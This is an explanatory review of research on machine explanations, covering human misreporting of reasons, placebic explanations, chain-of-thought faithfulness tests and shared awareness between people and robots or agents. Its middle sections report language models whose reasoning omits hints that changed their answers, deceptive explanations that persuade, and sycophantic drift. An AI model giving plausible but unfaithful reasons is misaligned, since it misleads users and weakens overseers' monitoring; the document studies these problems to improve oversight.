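A positive number supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the robot stops in the wrong place on 60 per cent of the trips when it is lost and on 2 per cent of other trips. Such a stop then has a weight of log 30, or about 3.4, for the hypothesis that the robot is lost. If its sensors report no errors on 20 per cent of the trips when it is lost and 80 per cent of the others, a clean report has a weight of about −1.4. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, the total is 2.0. But if the robot gets lost on only one trip in 100, the probability that it is lost now is only about 7 per cent. The weights leave out how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence, so a user who sees only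 the weights could easily overestimate the probability of a rare event.

This was less of a problem in the experiment, which used data with equal numbers of houses in each price range. The 302 participants judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They saw the model's recommendation with the evidence for it, the same evidence with the recommendation hidden, or the evidence for and against each price range.

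| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence only, recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People get better Brier scores when they are confident in their right answers and unsure of their wrong ones. People who saw evidence on all three prices had significantly better scores than the other two groups, and took no longer. Hiding the recommendation did not help by itself, though it did in the nutrition experiment. Le and colleagues suggest that the link between the explanation and the answer was easier to see in the nutrition experiment.

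But the design favoured the new format. The model was wrong about half of the houses, and anything that makes people agree with such a model less often is likely to help. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, recommendations would produce fewer of these two errors once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. Evidence can also mislead people, just as a recommendation can. In a second experiment, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw evidence on all three prices followed it.

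In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including one with no AI. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

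What did differ was how much evidence people required before accepting a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with the formula

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A person with c = 0 leans neither way, and a higher c means more caution. All three groups that received recommendations had significantly lower thresholds than the group with no AI, by 0.19 to 0.34. The group without recommendations was 0.09 lower, which was not significant.

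Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because measuring accuracy alone would miss it. The baseline threshold was very cautious, at 1.16, so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether this does harm depends on the task. It would be bad for an investigator who might accuse an innocent person, but possibly good for a nurse deciding whether to stop a robot that may be lost.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested the idea with 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers, who decided under time pressure whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They made significantly more correct decisions when AI gave them a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no significant improvement. But the two kinds of support did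 not differ significantly, so the study does not show that adding the recommendation caused the improvement. Neither kind slowed people down. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, so it may have worked partly as a forcing function.

Miller does not expect weighing hypotheses to be easy, and recommends it for important decisions that people rarely make and have time to think about. People may also like the idea of weighing hypotheses more than actually doing it. When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but among the providers in the emergency study, the most popular option was the one that included a recommendation.

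## Should machine explanations copy human ones if human ones can mislead?

People sometimes like explanation formats that do little to improve their decisions, and explanations that sound human may be among them. There is still a good practical case for copying human explanations. People have asked "why?" all their lives, so they can use a short answer about one or two causes without training, and they know to ask again if it isn't enough. They would learn nothing from a robot's raw log, because they couldn't follow it.

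The trouble is that people often give false explanations, and often fail to notice when they receive one.

### People misreport their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. The researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked.

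In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

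Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a response of that kind. The best evidence comes from a study by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a job application. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed what the effects would be. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were accurate about ratings of intelligence. For the other three qualities, correlations between the participants' reports and the real effects ranged from −0.31 to 0.14.

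Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Designers could hold machines to the same standard. If someone without access to a robot's records could have written the robot's explanation, the explanation's accuracy is not evidence that the robot used those records.

These experiments do not show that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes, and they accept that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Critics who reanalysed the job-application data found that participants had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, not whether they were aware of the process itself.

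That distinction may justify trusting introspection for some purposes, but it does not help the nurse, who wants to know the cause. A robot that copied how people explain themselves would give a plausible reason for a detour without checking its log. The objection is therefore to how people arrive at explanations of their own behavior. A robot can find the cause in its log and still explain it as a person would.

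### Reasons with nothing in them

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people listen to a reason or only notice that someone has given one. Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

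| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but had no effect for a large one. The famous result also rests on a difference of five people, since 14 of 15 agreed to the small favour after an empty reason and nine of 15 after none. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. When Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the experiment with different reasons, people's willingness to agree depended on the kind of reason, so they were presumably listening. According to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), other works have cited the original study 1,514 times, some of them uncritically.

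Researchers have since tested empty explanations with AI systems. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, showed 30 people a program's food recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, report that the real and empty explanations increased trust by the same amount. Other studies they review had different results, including one in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

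Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 189 people learned when Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. They practised on ten cases, and after each one an AI agent showed them the best age to claim. For one group it added an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. For another it added a useful one, that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A third group got no explanation.

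On ten new cases without help, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received empty ones and 2.87 for those who had received none. The group with useful explanations did significantly better than the group with empty ones, but the two were about equally satisfied with the agent, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which agent was teaching people anything. People who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who got none, so the results do not support the stronger claim that any explanation pleases people.

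### Plausible or faithful

A detailed explanation can still be false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, whether or not it reports what actually produced the output.

If the robot's neural network reacted to a shadow on the floor, "a bed was in the way" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The nurse might well rate it higher than the faithful one, "the camera image had a dark patch in the lower left". The nurse can judge only the explanation and the robot's behaviour, so to test faithfulness someone has to change the suspected cause and watch what happens. If an engineer lights up the floor and the robot then takes the short corridor, the shadow was the cause.

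Ratings of trust can also fail to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and others in which people saw language models' answers with either genuine or unfaithful explanations. People who saw only one kind trusted genuine and unfaithful explanations equally.

### True here, misleading elsewhere

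Even a faithful explanation of one decision can mislead people about others. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that most explanation tools build a simple model that imitates the complex one, often only for cases close to the one being explained. They argue that such explanations are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". They compare these explanations to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Physicists know roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but people who are given an AI explanation usually don't know its limits.

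An example adapted from Miller illustrates the problem. If you think a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee, learning that it has only three wings will not change your mind, because it has probably lost one. But if you learn that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. A single weight for the number of wings cannot describe both reactions.

The same thing can happen with the robot that chooses its route by adding up points. On a routine trip with the short corridor clear, the single point for visiting hours is enough to send it down the long corridor. "Because it is visiting hours" then truly and briefly explains why the robot took the long corridor rather than the short one. But a nurse who relies on that explanation will expect the same route for an urgent delivery an hour later. Urgency takes off 2 points, so the total falls below zero and the robot takes the short corridor.

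People's preference for one or two causes makes this mistake more likely, because a short explanation leaves out the conditions under which it holds. Mittelstadt and colleagues still want AI explanations to be contrastive, selective and interactive, like human ones. They also want people to be able to use the explanations to challenge a decision.

### Language models' stated reasons

All these problems can arise with language models. If someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it can reply in plain language with two or three reasons, adapt them to the question, and answer follow-up questions. According to theories of human explanation, this is a good form for an explanation, but a model can produce it just as fluently when the reasons are false.

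Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

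faithfulness rate = cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer.

This test is fair even by the standards of human explanation, which leaves out most causes. The hint is the difference between the two runs, so by Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of the changed answer should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) and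 hints that invited the model to agree with the user (53.9 per cent). How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did.

The exact rates are uncertain because a person or program has to judge what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A high rate also does not show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful, since the test checks for only one cause, the hint.

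Users may see even less of what influenced an answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search found signs of the hint in 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This measure is crude, because a keyword can appear without any statement that the hint affected the answer, but the gap is large. Palod and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the reasoning rather than the full text.

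People also cannot easily tell how a model uses the text it writes. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a reasoning text affected later ones, then asked people to identify those steps. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

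### What unfaithful explanations do to trust

A misleading explanation may make people trust a system more. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people did a task with an unreliable system whose accuracy they could hardly judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. Deliberate deception can also convince people, as the title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) indicates.

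To test several kinds of explanation, Palod and colleagues asked each participant to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but could not easily solve the problems themselves. The table covers four of the five groups, each with 25 people. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other two columns.

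| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, because both kinds of explanation increased acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted (47.3 per cent). Arguments on both sides look best for catching mistakes, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so their six-percentage-point advantage over no explanation could easily be due to chance. The study also did not check which explanations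 were faithful.

Explanations may also falsely reassure language models that check other systems. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the judges' stated confidence. A control test with uninformative text indicated that the presence of text alone caused this increase. Explanations also seemed to make the judges worse at noticing when a forecast was based on abnormal data. The study had no human judges, so it can't show how people would react.

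### Faithful content in a familiar form

One reply to these objections is to choose an explanation's content for its faithfulness and its form for its psychology. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, did this for a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, while it displayed a trait such as sycophancy and while it displayed the opposite. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers, v, that represents the trait. Just before each reply, their program takes the current activations, a, and calculates a score:

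score = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

The score is higher the further the activations point in the direction of the trait. To check the scores, the researchers prompted the model to display each of six traits at specified levels, and the scores closely followed those levels. After this check, they displayed the scores in a simple circular chart beside the chat.

In an experiment with 246 people, those who saw the chart were better at anticipating and evaluating the chatbot's behaviour, and less overconfident. A chart that changed during the conversation helped more than a fixed one. The effects were modest. The chart can't explain why the chatbot agreed with a user rather than correcting them, because it measures traits, not the reasons for a particular reply.

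Choosing an explanation's content for faithfulness deals with misreported reasons when a system keeps records of its decisions, as a route planner can. This is harder with a neural network, which may have no faithful explanation that is also short and familiar. Content and form are also hard to separate, because picking one cause out of five to suit the listener changes the content. It is safer to select only among causes that have passed a test, and to keep any cause whose omission would lead the listener to a wrong prediction. In the visiting-hours example, the robot would have to add that urgent deliveries are different.

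Another reply is to let users test an explanation against the system's behaviour, a test that an empty explanation fails because it predicts nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that people use simplified models to ask "what if?" questions, within the range where the models are accurate. But to test the explanation, users have to put the question to the real system, because checking a simplified model against itself can't expose its errors. If the nurse marks the next delivery as urgent on the robot's map and the planned route changes, the nurse learns that visiting hours are not the only thing that affects the route.

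But people test only the causes they think of. Few shoppers would have thought of rearranging the stockings, and a user who doesn't suspect that a hint influenced a chatbot won't repeat the question without the hint. Developers can run such tests systematically before release, as Young did. Some actions, such as deleting a file, are also unsafe to repeat as a test.

A system can also state what its explanation leaves out. This is the most direct answer to Mittelstadt and colleagues, who want people to know where a simplified model stops being accurate. People can learn to recognise such gaps, as Xuan and colleagues found with their chatbot. But designers can disclose only the omissions they know about, such as the fact that the robot's message covers only the current trip. Disclosure can't reveal an influence that nobody has detected, which is the problem with the missing hints.

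People can treat a language model's stated reasons as a justification for its answer even if nobody can test whether those reasons are faithful. A reader can check the arithmetic in a solution, or look up the facts in an argument, without knowing how the model reached its answer. The participants in Palod and colleagues' study mostly lacked the knowledge to make such checks. For people like them, the interface should at least not present the reasons as a record of how the model decided.

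## Do the theories support explanation on request or continuous shared awareness?

Most of the explanations in the experiments so far, such as a chart beside a prediction or a paragraph under an answer, came with a finished decision. In explanation on request, a system gives this kind of explanation only when someone asks. Continuous shared awareness means that the system keeps people up to date while it works, so they understand what it is doing without asking. The delivery robot could offer explanation on request through a "why?" button on its screen. To support shared awareness, a map at the ward desk could show the robot's position, planned route and any corridor it has marked as blocked.

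Philosophers and psychologists developed most theories of explanation by thinking about questions and answers. Much of the research on shared awareness comes from people who watched teams work in operating theatres, cockpits and control rooms. Unsurprisingly, the two groups favour different designs.

### Why wait for a question?

Until the nurse asks a question, the robot doesn't know which foil the nurse has in mind, or whether there is one. If it explains itself unasked, it has to cover many foils or guess at one, so it can't answer as briefly as Winikoff's program could when given a foil.

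People also need fewer explanations than a machine could give, which fits Alam's finding that explanations made a difference to users only at critical points. If the robot makes 40 trips a day and detours on one in ten, a commentary on every trip would give the nurse 36 messages about trips that nobody had wondered about.

Unwanted messages can do harm as well as waste time. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, mention research on aviation accidents to which interruptions contributed. For example, pilots going through a checklist miss a critical step when an air traffic controller asks them for information. Answering a question distracts a pilot but takes a robot almost no effort, so there is a good case for letting the person choose when to ask.

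### Why the question may never come

Klein and colleagues still want machines to signal more than they do now. Their chapter extends the linguist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to "joint activity", in which people intend to work together and each person's actions depend on the other's. By this definition, two researchers who each write half of a paper and then join the halves are working in parallel rather than jointly.

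Joint activity requires participants who can predict one another, share enough common ground, and can redirect one another when conditions change. They also need what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination takes, including repairing common ground when it breaks down and telling the others before dropping out.

One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice. If Alice hasn't agreed to lead him and turns down a lot of side streets, Bob may decide she is lost and drive off on his own. Alice then wonders where she lost him and circles back. If they had agreed on the convoy beforehand, Alice would have driven so that he could keep up, and each would have signalled before leaving.

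Common ground often fails in a way that explanation on request handles poorly. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't realize they should know it, so they don't ask, and the first person takes the silence as a sign that all is well. Suppose the robot's battery is low and it is going to skip the four o'clock round. A nurse who doesn't know that the robot ever skips rounds won't ask about it. A robot that explains itself only on request would display nothing, and its designers might even count the lack of questions as a success.

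Asking doesn't always help either. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which researchers gave an airliner a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make the plane harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having trouble. The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was keeping it level and was too busy to follow the discussion. He assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. The first officer's answer was honest and came on request, but it misled the captain because neither man knew what the other was thinking.

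Similar failures happen with machines. In a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, pilots had programmed the flight computer with a runway and several altitude limits for the descent. Air traffic control then changed the runway. When the pilots entered the new one, the computer deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, only two recovered in time to keep within the limits. Another 12 noticed too late, and four never noticed or understood what had happened.

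A "why?" button would have been useless to the four who noticed nothing, and probably to most of the 12. A message that the limits were gone would have given all 18 a chance to respond. This is good evidence that a system should announce a change that cancels a user's earlier instruction. It is weaker evidence for continuous updates, because one message at the right moment would have been enough.

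Klein and colleagues cite Earl Wiener's observation that cockpit automation often leaves pilots wondering what it is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Only one of these is a why-question. The household-robot survey by Wachowiak and colleagues likewise found that people often wanted to know what the robot had done or was doing. To answer the pilots' other two questions, a machine has to show its current state and next actions. A robot that people can see can do some of this through legible movement.

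The theory is a limited guide to machines. Klein and colleagues developed it from cases such as relay races, traffic and football coaching, and did not test whether machines that signal more make better partners. They also accepted that no machine of the time could fully enter into a Basic Compact. The researcher William Clancey thought even "collaboration" was the wrong word for what people do with software agents, and preferred to call them assistants. Still, the pilots needed to know about the altitude limits whether or not the flight computer counted as a colleague.

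### Explaining during an operation

An explanation can also arrive when users are too busy for it. Woods and Patterson (2000) use this in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* to explain why people ignored or stopped using many expert systems that diagnosed faults. In a power plant or a spacecraft, one fault sets off others, and the people in charge suddenly have more to monitor, more hypotheses to consider and more colleagues to inform. The expert system worked out a diagnosis and explained it only at the end, when its users were likely to be busiest. The explanation was also separate from the other displays, so users had to look away from the process and work out how the diagnosis fitted with everything else.

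Woods and Patterson claim that people solving a problem together tend to give the basis for their assessments as they go, which builds common ground they can use later. They cite *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations* (Johannesen, Cook and Woods, 1994), a study of anaesthetists during neurosurgical operations. An anaesthetist can't stop the patient's heart and lungs to look for a fault, so the team has to diagnose a problem while keeping the patient stable. The researchers studied how team members helped one another stay aware of the state of the patient and the state of the diagnosis, and compared this with an AI system that supplies a diagnosis and an explanation.

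Klein and colleagues quote an exchange from a neurosurgical operation that shows how little people need to say when they have this common ground. The senior anaesthetist had left during a quiet period to check on another case. The patient's heart rate then dropped, and the junior anaesthetist treated it and paged the senior one. The treatment overshot, and the heart rate rose too high. The senior anaesthetist returned, looked at the monitors and remarked that the patient was "nice and tachycardic" (had a fast heartbeat). The junior replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic" (a slow one). That reply told the senior anaesthetist that the heart rate had been low before it was high, and the two could start looking for the cause.

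The senior anaesthetist's remark invited an explanation and the junior gave one, so the example does not favour continuous awareness over explanation on request. The explanation could be so short because the senior anaesthetist already knew the patient and the operation, and had just read the monitors. Someone from another department would have needed several minutes of background.

The failure of the expert systems is also weaker evidence against explanation on request than it may seem. The systems gave their explanations on a separate display when they had finished, whether or not the timing suited the user. Woods and Patterson draw on observations and earlier case studies, which can't separate the effects of the timing from those of the separate display. Users who can choose when to ask can at least wait for a quiet moment, but they may most need an explanation when they have the least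 time to ask for it and read it.

Some researchers doubt that common ground explains much about such teams. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) had trouble applying Clark's theory to talk in an operating room and, in *Reconsidering common ground*, called common ground "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism". Their criticism is compatible with surgeons and anaesthetists keeping one another informed, but it gives designers reason to be wary of treating common ground as something a machine can simply store in a file.

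### Awareness without interruption

Continuous awareness would not be worthwhile if it required continuous messages. NASA's mission controllers maintained it with less effort by talking over "voice loops", audio channels that other controllers could listen to. For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods observed controllers for over 130 hours, during parts of four shuttle missions and 27 simulations, and interviewed them when work was slow.

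A controller typically listened to about four loops at once and spoke on one. In one simulation, the controller for mechanical systems saw an abrupt change in her data. She listened to the astronauts' channel for signs of trouble, warned a colleague and discussed the readings with her support staff. Then, without having asked for an explanation, she heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a power line had failed, which would account for her readings. She then asked the electrical controller whether he could fix the fault.

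Listening in also gave people time to prepare. During one mission, the mechanical systems controller announced a hydraulic leak, and many others began listening to that controller's discussions with support staff. They heard a recommendation to cut the mission from seven days to three. When the flight director later asked each of them how a shorter mission would affect their systems, they had already started working out the answer.

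Several features kept the loops from overwhelming people. One mission used 164 loops, but each controller picked the few that mattered and adjusted the volume of each. Controllers used the flight director's loop only for important matters and spoke briefly on it, leaving the details to loops that fewer people heard. They could also hear how busy a colleague was before interrupting. Patterson and colleagues quote a similar observation about aircraft carriers, where experienced crew "monitor for deviations" more than they listen to the chatter.

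Patterson and colleagues did not compare teams with and without voice loops, so their study shows how controllers used the loops but not how much the loops helped. The controllers were also specialists who monitored a spacecraft full-time, whereas a nurse has patients to look after and can't learn to notice the odd remark in constant robot speech. A nurse's equivalent of a voice loop would have to be silent and readable at a glance, like the map at the desk.

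### Shared understanding in long projects

When AI agents write code or analyse data for days, the people involved come and go, and may not look at the work for hours. This problem mostly doesn't arise in the operating theatre.

The older theory of shared mental models bears on this question. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that teams coordinate better when their members have compatible understandings of the task and of one another. This includes knowing the task's goals, procedures and equipment, as well as each member's role and strengths. Members don't all have to know the same things, but they have to know enough about their differences to work around them. Studies of human teams have repeatedly linked this kind of shared knowledge with better performance. In explainable AI, the understanding is usually one-way,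 because the user learns about the system but the system builds no model of the user.

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that giving everyone access to the same information is not enough, because its significance changes. In one of their examples, one scientist sets the hypothesis, another oversees data collection, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. Suppose the first scientist narrows the hypothesis after a meeting but doesn't update the project's specification file. The agent can still read the file, but if it follows the file exactly, its code will test the old hypothesis. If the statistician asks why it ran that test, the agent can faithfully answer that the specification called for it, without revealing that the specification was out of date.

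They call what the team has lost "coordination continuity", the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on. In their account, a team builds this basis, acts on it, drifts away from it as circumstances change, and has to rebuild it. Nobody can do this all the time, so they look for "consequential moments" when rebuilding is worth the effort. In the example, the statistician's review would be one such moment, but the start of the analysis would be better because the agent would not yet have wasted any work.

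The same thing can happen without any AI. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami that an airline dispatcher rerouted to avoid thunderstorms. A second air traffic control centre put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the centre knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other planes, thought the matter was settled. The plane circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew had to fly through them. The second centre had received the new route without the reason for it. An agent that passes a task to another agent could also fail to pass on the reason.

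More documentation may not solve the problem. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others, which found that giving agents files with background on a project made them more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success. The evidence for Lindley and colleagues' account is thin. It comes from earlier research and three cases: a scientific team, a machine-learning team and their own experiments with a shared workspace. They followed four people on the scientific team between March and June 2026, through six interviews, five observed working sessions and some chat transcripts. They say the cases are meant to illustrate and generate ideas, and that nobody has yet tested the framework.

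### What builders want to see

Agents that work in groups also exchange messages that nobody could follow in full. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) examines what "transparency" means to people who build such systems. It draws on interviews with 13 employees of one large technology company, all of whom had built a multi-agent tool based on language models and used it in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer.

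The interviewees wanted different things. Some thought users mainly need to know a system's limits. One pointed out that products come with a list of what they can do but very rarely one of what they can't. Others saw transparency as a tool for developers, who need to see the inner workings to find bugs. One of them thought it was too early to offer much of this to ordinary users. Another favored detailed visibility for developers and higher-level summaries for users. Yet another wanted logs that let both groups trace the agents' communication step by step.

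These wishes support different approaches. A summary of what the agents are doing supports continuous awareness, while a log supports explanation on request, since users consult it when they have a question. A list of limits fits neither approach because users need it before the work starts. It is a global explanation that helps them judge which parts of the work to watch.

The interviews show what 13 early builders at one company thought, but not what helps people supervise agents. The builders were partly guessing when they spoke about ordinary users. Because they had chosen to build these systems, they may also have had more patience with logs than most people.

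### Showing drift during a conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can change so gradually that no single reply is surprising. For example, it might agree with the user a little more readily each time while its tone stays the same. The user then has no reason to ask for an explanation, so explanation on request is little help. Karny and colleagues meant their chart of traits, displayed beside the chat, for this situation. They also included a panel that showed how a trait had changed over the whole conversation.

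Their experiment compared having no chart, a fixed chart, and a chart that updated at every turn. Participants read the standing instructions that gave a chatbot its role, then predicted how it would behave. After talking to it for a limited time, they judged how it had behaved. They did this with a helpful assistant and with a chatbot playing a character. Both charts improved people's predictions and judgements by about 0.36 standard deviations. The updating chart beat the fixed one by 0.32, and people found the two about equally usable.

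This is the most direct evidence here that continuously displaying something about a system's internal state can help ordinary users. The display was useful partly because Karny and colleagues limited it to six traits to avoid overwhelming people. The scores were also ready before each reply, so in principle a user could anticipate a change.

These findings may not generalise far. The researchers checked the chart's scores using prompts written by another model. Three people, including one of the study's authors, rated 60 of these prompts on a ten-point scale and came within about one point of the intended level on average. The scores may track unprompted drift less well than they track levels set by a prompt. More importantly, the participants' task was to judge the chatbot, whereas a programmer with an agent running in another window has other work to do. The main objection to continuous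 displays is that they compete with that work. A harder test would give people a second task and measure how well they did both.

### What each theory predicts

The theories are relevant to different parts of the choice, and most were not designed to settle it. The table gives the prediction that follows most naturally from each theory and the kind of task for which it seems most useful.

| Theory | Prediction | Tasks it suits |
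|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | Answers to requests will be shorter and better aimed, because the person asking can name the foil. | Single decisions that can wait for a question |
| Explanation selection | People will value an unasked explanation mostly when something abnormal has happened. | Routine work with rare exceptions |
| Grounding | Small updates, each with a chance to respond, will work better than one long account at the end. | Work in which people's knowledge keeps changing |
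| Folk explanation of action | People will ask for an agent's reasons once they have seen what it did. | Intentional actions by agents with recorded goals |
| Goal inference | Visible behaviour will keep people aware of a goal without messages. | Movement that people can watch |
| Data-frame theory | Requests will fail when a wrong frame makes everything look normal. | Monitoring and diagnosis |
| Mental models | People will need a general account of the system as well as news of what it is doing. | Repeated use of the same system |
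| Joint activity | Machines that signal their status, intentions and changes of plan will cause fewer surprises. | Fast work in which each side depends on the other |

For some tasks, explanation on request is clearly enough. Someone whose loan application a program has rejected had no part in the program's work and no reason to follow it, so they need only an answer to "why was I rejected?" At the other extreme, the pilots in the simulator shared control of a descending plane with the flight computer and had little time to correct it. Joint activity theory fits their situation much better than a theory of questions and answers.

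Most work with robots and software agents falls between these cases, and there explanation on request and shared awareness depend on each other. Awareness gives people something to ask about. A nurse who has just walked through the short corridor, and sees on the map that the robot has marked it as blocked, knows what to ask. Without the map, the nurse might only notice that the delivery was late.

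Requests, in turn, allow the display to stay small, because the map doesn't have to explain every route if the nurse can press a button when one looks odd. The map should still show evidence that doesn't fit, such as a doorway that isn't where the robot expected it. Otherwise, it could keep reinforcing a wrong frame.

A faithful answer to a question asked later also depends on what the system recorded at the time. If the robot stores only its route, it can't look up an hour later why it took a detour. So a system needs to record its reasons continuously, even if nobody looks at them until something goes wrong.

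Finally, an agent that is about to delete files, drop a user's earlier instruction or abandon a task should say so first without waiting to be asked, since an explanation afterwards comes too late to change anything. For a step that is easy to undo, such as renaming a draft, a log entry is usually enough. The hard cases are actions that look routine to the agent but matter to the user for reasons the agent doesn't know. The flight computer deleted the altitude limits because its designers had treated a new runway as a fresh start. A rule to announce only important changes would have worked only if the designers had known that this one was important.
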